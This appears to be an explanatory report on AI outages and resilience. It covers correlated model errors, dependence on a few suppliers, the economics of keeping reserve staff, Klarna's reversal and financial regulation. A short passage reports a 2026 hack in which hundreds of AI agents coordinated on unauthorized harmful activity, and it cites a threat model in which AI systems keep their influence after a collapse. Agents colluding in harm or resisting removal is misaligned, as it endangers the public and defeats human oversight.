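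The cluster might also be partly chance. Walker (2026), *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, gives mixed evidence from Downdetector, which collects problem reports from the public. Downdetector received nearly six million US reports in the week ending November 16, the most in a year, but it counted only three major outages in 30 days, compared with a typical five. This count omits failures in classified networks, which the public can't report. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that cascading failures were decades old and that the incidents had little in common. Woods blamed organizations for cutting tests and cross-checks to work faster. Counting the outages caused by patches would require reports as detailed as those from AWS and Cloudflare, which name the change that started each failure.

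### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A company can protect itself from a supplier's outage by keeping another supplier's model ready. This also protects it from the first model's mistakes, but only if the second model makes different ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models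 answered correctly, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate how often models make the same mistakes, because a tempting wrong option attracts all of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested forecasts instead, asking models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already settled. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while Spiro cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The models are now old. Some had probably seen the outcomes in their training data, but the correlation hardly changed when Spiro removed the questions that looked most affected.

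Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for what correlation costs. If each model's error has variance *σ*² and the average correlation between two models is *ρ*, the average of *N* models has an error variance of

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*² / *N* + *ρσ*².

Adding models shrinks the first term toward zero but leaves the second unchanged. Dividing *σ*² by this total gives the number of independent models that would do equally well.

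| Correlation of errors | Worth of 3 models | Worth of 10 models | Worth of any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Spiro's three models are therefore equivalent to little more than one independent model, while ten people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to more than three and a half independent people.

Agreement among AI models helps when the models are right. In a market simulated by Ross and colleagues, the price stayed closer to the true value as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same misleading commentary claiming that the asset was overvalued. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the error with random traders. The simulated market had only one asset and was far simpler than a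 real one. In a separate test of seven models, pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. That test had only 21 pairs, too few to overturn Kim and colleagues' finding that the provider matters.

Different people also make the same mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently. The programs failed together far more often than chance would explain. AI-written programs also tend to fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which a majority vote among five versions improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the versions had failed independently.

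Using different models still reduces errors, though by less than the number of models suggests. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models produced their text by checking how well their answers to the same prompts compressed together. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups chosen at random. For the city, a second model is a good backup when its AI supplier goes down, but it may well make the same mistake of filing the question about smoke and bottled oxygen as an odor complaint.

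### Dependence on a few suppliers

Few companies build their own AI models, and most models run in the data centers of a few cloud companies. UK financial regulators think this could cause wider trouble. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) explains that one fault in a popular model could affect every firm that uses it, and that no firm can see how many others depend on the same supplier. The UK has a regime for supervising critical suppliers directly, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) forecast that it would cover major AI providers by the end of 2026.

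Insurers worry about the same concentration, because one failure could bring claims from many customers at once. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that most AI application developers keep backups with other providers, ready to take over immediately, and that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses.

Those backups could be overwhelmed if everybody switched at once. If a supplier with a share *s* of the market fails and its customers spread themselves evenly over the rest, each remaining supplier's load is multiplied by

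1 / (1 − *s*).

If a supplier with 10% of the market failed and its customers moved to the other suppliers, the others' work would grow by only 11%, but if it had half the market, their work would double. Lending between neighbors, which Woods recommends, is also vulnerable to large failures. A customer can test its backup model by switching to it on an ordinary day, but this doesn't show whether the backup would have room during a large outage.

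### Could a cascade become unrecoverable?

All these services came back, usually within a day, which is the best argument against expecting a catastrophe. Their engineers had simple tools that still worked, such as an old copy of a file and the ability to turn the automation off. The conditions for a permanent failure are only partly present.

People can still provide most essential services without AI, though more slowly. Most US businesses still don't use it, and PocketOS's customers could rebuild their bookings by hand. Working without AI will become harder as organizations cut staff and those who remain lose practice. Gruetzemacher lists long dependence on AI, along with the loss of survival skills, as one way people could lose control by accident.

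Cloudflare's bad file reached its whole network within minutes, which shows that failures can already spread faster than people react. But an online shop that lost its website as a result probably didn't bring down many other companies. In the cascade formula, the first failure was enormous, but *R* stayed well below 1 outside Cloudflare. *R* could rise if more AI agents trade with and respond to each other.

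Shared weaknesses in backups are the condition with the most evidence, because models often make the same mistakes. Repairs have also depended on failed systems. AWS had to restore some of its internal tools before it could fix the rest, and many Cloudflare customers couldn't log in to the control panel. In both cases, engineers had another way to get access.

No outage here involved AI systems that resisted removal. Tieman and Markou describe the nearest case, the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that nobody had authorized. Few of them refused. The hack is good evidence that many similar agents can misbehave together, but much weaker evidence for Christiano's last step, in which AI systems keep their influence after a collapse and people can't take it back.

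Heavier reliance on AI makes most of the five conditions more likely at once, so the chance of all five holding in a future crisis could be much higher than if they were independent. If they were independent and each had a 30% chance, all five would hold in about one in 400 crises.

Past recoveries are also limited evidence about a more automated future. Christiano worries that people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to prepare. Gruetzemacher proposes a defense against accidental cascades that doesn't depend on such a warning: automatic circuit breakers that cut connections between systems, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, with larger versions for whole networks or countries. These should work well against failures that spread only through connections, but they wouldn't help much if every system had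 already made the same mistake independently. Disconnecting a network that hospitals or power companies rely on could also do serious harm, so those organizations would need a way to keep working without it.

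## Will organizations pay for spare capacity?

A hospital or bank that can keep working without its automation has to pay for that ability every year, even though it won't need it in most years. All three views call for some kind of reserve, whether people who can take over, agents that can start within a minute, or a simple fallback that engineers have tested. Whether organizations will keep paying for it once the automation seems to work depends mainly on economics.

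### Why managers cut reserves

A manager who cuts reserve staff saves a known sum this year, and the saving appears in the accounts. Keeping those staff can limit the harm from a failure, but nobody can point to the damage they prevented.

In a 2009 book, Hollnagel called the underlying choice the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People never have enough time and information to check and prepare for everything, so they are thorough about some things and take shortcuts with others. The shortcuts usually work, which encourages people to take them again. Hollnagel argues that these shortcuts explain both why work normally goes well and why it occasionally goes badly wrong. After an accident, investigators criticize shortcuts that managers were happy with before.

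Suppose that reserve staff cost $2 million a year and reduce the loss from a major failure from $50 million to $10 million. If *p* is the yearly chance of such a failure, the reserve saves *p* × $40 million a year on average. It pays for itself when

*p* > 2 / 40 = 5%,

or one failure every 20 years.

Suppose the true chance of failure is 10% a year, so the reserve saves an average of $4 million a year and costs $2 million. A manager who cuts it anyway and stays in the job for four years has a 66% chance of leaving before any failure happens, with credit for $8 million in savings. Companies are slow to learn from experience that this is a mistake, because a decade without a failure is only modest evidence that they can do without the reserve. A company with a 10% yearly chance of failure will get through ten years without one 35% of the time, compared with 82% for a company with a 2% chance.

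The 5% threshold also depends heavily on the other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Yearly chance above which the reserve pays |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The reserve copes only half the time | 10% |
| The firm can lose at most $20 million before it goes bankrupt | 20% |
| Reserve staff do other work worth $1.5 million a year | 1.25% |

The last row suggests that the easiest way to make a reserve affordable could be to have reserve staff spend ordinary days checking a sample of the cases the AI handled. This is useful and keeps them familiar with the work. But they must be able to drop the checking at once, or the company will have no reserve when it needs one.

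### Losses that fall on outsiders

The bankruptcy row is one case of a more general problem. A firm compares the cost of a reserve with its own losses, but others usually bear part of the damage. If the firm in the example bears 40% of the loss from a failure, the reserve saves it $16 million per failure instead of $40 million, and its threshold for keeping the reserve rises to 12.5%. If the true chance of failure is 8%, the reserve would save $3.2 million a year in total but only $1.28 million for the firm, so the firm correctly calculates that it will save money by cutting the reserve.

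The hours that San Francisco's dispatchers spent on hold with Waymo were a loss of this kind. The risk to the neighbor on bottled oxygen when the city's phone line fails is another example, because the budget office doesn't bear it.

Governments can shift some of these losses back to the firm. The US Department of Transportation imposed a $140 million penalty on Southwest Airlines for its 2022 scheduling failure, which did not involve AI agents. In the example, a penalty equal to the outsiders' losses would bring the firm's threshold back to 5%, provided the firm expects to pay it and can afford it.

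Firms may also have more to gain from preparation than they think. Brian Jackson of RAND argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that firms and countries should judge AI by its net benefit, after subtracting the cost of accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a late adopter that handles incidents better could overtake an early one. Suppose one firm adopts agents now and each year gains $10 million but loses $4 million to incidents. A competitor spends two years preparing, then gains the same amount each year but loses only $1 million. The competitor catches up six years from now, when each firm has netted $36 million.

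Jackson's argument rests on hypothetical futures, and competition can defeat it, because an early adopter may take its rival's customers before the six years are up. The argument also applies only to costs that the firm itself bears. But few firms seem well prepared. In a 2026 Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

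### The case for cutting

Evidence on doctors and students suggests that people who do little except wait for a failure might lose their skill. A company can then pay the full price for reserve staff who can handle a failure only half the time.

The money might also do more good elsewhere. Suppose that spending $2 million a year on better software would reduce the chance of a major failure from 10% to 1%. That would save $4.5 million a year on average, while the reserve staff would save $4 million. Once the chance is 1%, adding the staff as well would save only $400,000 a year for another $2 million. But this argument depends on the 1%, which is an estimate. If the true figure is 6%, the staff are worth adding too, and Woods's research suggests that organizations tend to underestimate the risk that remains.

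Customers may prefer the automated service too. Andersen (2026), in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga*, interviewed the technology chief of Lunar, a Nordic digital bank, who said that 80% of customer sessions end without a person's help. He said 70% of those sessions get the top satisfaction rating, a higher share than when people answered everything. The sessions the AI finishes alone are probably the easier ones, which would raise its ratings. Still, a bank that kept people on those sessions only as a reserve would pay more for a service that customers may not like better.

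The strongest argument for cutting spare capacity is that agents can quickly add more during a surge of familiar work, so a company has less reason to pay people to wait. But extra copies have the same faults as the original, so more copies of the city's phone service would repeat its mistake of filing odor complaints. Copies also usually depend on the same supplier. During Amazon's outage in October 2025, customers in the affected region couldn't reliably start new servers for hours, so a company running its agent there couldn't have counted on adding copies when it needed them.

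A company can put a price on this. Suppose that 60% of major failures are plain surges that extra agents handle as well as people do, and that the other 40% disable or mislead the agents. Reserve staff now make a difference only in the second group, and their threshold becomes

2 / (0.4 × 40) = 12.5%.

Agents therefore weaken the case for reserve staff considerably, but they don't remove it. The 40% figure matters most here, and it is hard to know. A company could start by reviewing its past incidents and identifying those in which more copies of the same agent would have helped.

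### Ways to keep capacity

Most practices that preserve capacity are plausible but have little direct evidence behind them, because nobody has randomly assigned organizations to use them and then observed how those organizations handled a crisis.

**Manual work and unassisted practice.** A company can rotate people through jobs done entirely by hand, or have them work without AI for short periods. Rotation preserves more, including knowledge of the tools and of whom to call. Studies of lost skill show why practice might be needed, but not how much is enough. Liu and colleagues suggest periodic unaided tasks for less experienced workers, but as a way to check whether AI is speeding up their learning or hiding a loss of skill.

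**Failure drills.** The main evidence for drills comes from Mission Control and the companies that run large websites, which have relied on them for years. Liu and colleagues recommend rehearsing for periods when the AI is unavailable or gives degraded output. The second is harder because staff get no clear signal that anything is wrong. They also point out that the person best able to help may be busy elsewhere in a real emergency, and that a team is fragile if every difficult case goes to the same specialist. A drill could check for this by leaving the specialist out.

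A second supplier protects well against outages but less well against mistakes, since different models often make the same ones. The backup also needs regular use. A company that sends it 5% of ordinary traffic will find out early when a change to its own systems has broken the connection.

A company can cut jobs in stages so that it can still reverse course. Suppose it plans to cut 40 jobs that cost $80,000 each a year. Keeping 20 of them for another six months costs $800,000. If there is a one in five chance that the company will need those workers, and losing them would then cost $5 million in poor service, hiring and training, waiting avoids an average loss of $1 million.

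Commonwealth Bank could reverse its 45 job cuts within weeks because the staff were still there. They could stay or take a voluntary exit payment, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. By contrast, IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) names Ford and the payments company Klarna among firms that are having to hire again after AI fell short of expectations. These reports show that some firms cut too far, but firms that managed without the staff they cut seldom make the news.

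**Agreements to lend staff.** Sharing a reserve can be far cheaper than keeping one alone. Suppose each of ten cities has a 5% chance in any week of needing 20 extra people for its phone line. Separate reserves would require 200 people in total. If the emergencies are independent, a shared pool of 40 is enough in about 99% of weeks. Taiwan's hospitals similarly divided the victims of the dust explosion among themselves, and American power companies routinely lend each other repair crews after storms. But if all ten cities use the same AI supplier and it fails, the pool can provide only four of the 20 people each city needs.

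### Klarna's partial return to human service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is the best-known firm to cut human customer service and then bring some of it back. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents (Fortune, 2024). The assistant handled two-thirds of customer service chats, and conversations lasted two minutes on average instead of 11. Klarna expected it to add $40 million to that year's profit.

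In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality, according to Fortune (2025). Klarna began a pilot in which people would work flexible shifts from home, somewhat like Uber drivers. The change was smaller than the reversal many headlines described. heise online's *After AI offensive* explains that several thousand advisers at outside companies had been serving Klarna's customers all along, and that the new hires were a small group. The trade publication CX Dive reported that one aim was to replace those outside workers. A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna was "very much still AI-first".

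The AI assistant's workload kept growing, and by the third quarter of 2025 the company calculated that it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Yet customer service and operations cost $50 million that quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier, according to CX Dive. The AI could still have saved money, because the number of active users grew by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. But like Commonwealth Bank's figure for avoided calls, the $60 million depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the AI, and outsiders can't check it against the accounts.

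Klarna says customers are as satisfied with the AI as with human agents, which is hard to reconcile with Siemiatkowski's admission about quality. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had lost representatives with institutional knowledge. Siemiatkowski later said that nobody had lost a job, because the agents worked for outside companies that moved them to other clients, according to CX Dive. This was better for the agents than a layoff, but it hurt Klarna's ability to respond in a crisis about as much, because people who knew its customers were now serving other companies.

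Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* says that customers whose problem the assistant can't solve can ask for a human agent or a callback. But Klarna also reported that its headcount fell by 49% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, while revenue roughly doubled.

Siemiatkowski describes human service as a "VIP experience", which is a reason to keep enough people for customers who want them on an ordinary day. A reserve for emergencies would have to be larger. If the AI stopped, the remaining workers would have to take on the work of 853 agents. That would mean 28% more work each for 3,000 outside advisers, or 85% more for 1,000. Flexible shifts could provide a cheap reserve, because Klarna would pay only for the hours people work. Those people would need regular shifts to stay in practice, and a way to sign in when Klarna's systems are down.

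### What financial rules require

Klarna's main subsidiary is a licensed bank, so the decision isn't entirely its own. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Firms must have redundancy for all critical components of their computer and communications systems, according to the text in Advisera's *Article 11*. They must test their recovery plans at least once a year and after any substantive change to systems that support critical or important functions. Handing one of those functions to an AI agent would presumably count as such a change.

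The detailed standards also require a recovery plan to specify the conditions that activate it (Springlex, *Article 26 ICT response and recovery plans*, 2024). This is useful because it makes a firm decide in advance when to act, instead of debating it while the margin shrinks. But most of the redundancy DORA requires is in technology, so a bank might meet the requirement by adding a second AI supplier and no staff.

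The UK's rules focus on the customer, requiring a firm to identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption it can allow before the harm becomes intolerable. A bank might decide, for example, that customers must never go more than two hours without a way to report a stolen card. Since March 31, 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within these tolerances during "severe but plausible" disruptions. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the rules treat disruptions as inevitable and aim to keep the most important services running or restore them in time.

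This approach leaves a firm free to use people, machines or both. It also deals with losses to outsiders, because the tolerance depends on harm to customers and markets, regardless of the firm's own losses. The firm is still responsible if a supplier fails. The weakness is that each firm sets its own tolerances and designs its own tests. In 2024 the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found limited evidence that firms were testing their response plans, and wanted them to move from desk exercises to tests that produce data, according to Financial Institutions News (2024).

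By March 2026 the regulator saw good progress. The FCA's *Operational resilience* review names the outages at Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare as plausible scenarios that firms should consider. The FCA says new rules on reporting incidents and suppliers will apply from 2027. Over time, such reports could also make estimates of the yearly chance of failure more reliable.

The EU and UK rules treat AI agents like any other technology or outside service, but they apply only to finance, so they don't cover a robotaxi company or a city phone line. Guidance written specifically for agents has focused on other issues. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary and deals mainly with limiting what agents can do and deciding where a person must approve their actions.

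Neither DORA nor the UK rules expressly require a test in which a firm loses its AI during a surge in demand. DORA requires firms to have systems that can handle peak volumes and to test recovery from failures, but it doesn't specify that those tests take place at peak volume. The scenarios in the FCA's rulebook include the loss of technology, suppliers or key staff, but not a surge in demand.

Separate tests can miss the problem. Suppose that AI handles 80% of a bank's contacts, as at Lunar, and people handle the rest.

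| Test | Contacts for people, compared with an ordinary day |
|---|---|
| Demand doubles and the AI works | 2 times |
| The AI stops and demand is normal | 5 times |
| The AI stops and demand doubles | 10 times |

The work would grow somewhat less than this, because the contacts that AI normally handles tend to be quick. Even so, a bank whose staff could handle up to five times their usual workload would pass the first two tests and fail the third. The third is also the most realistic, since customers who can't get an answer from the AI will try again, and many will phone. UK firms are free to choose this scenario themselves, and it is hard to deny that it is severe and plausible.
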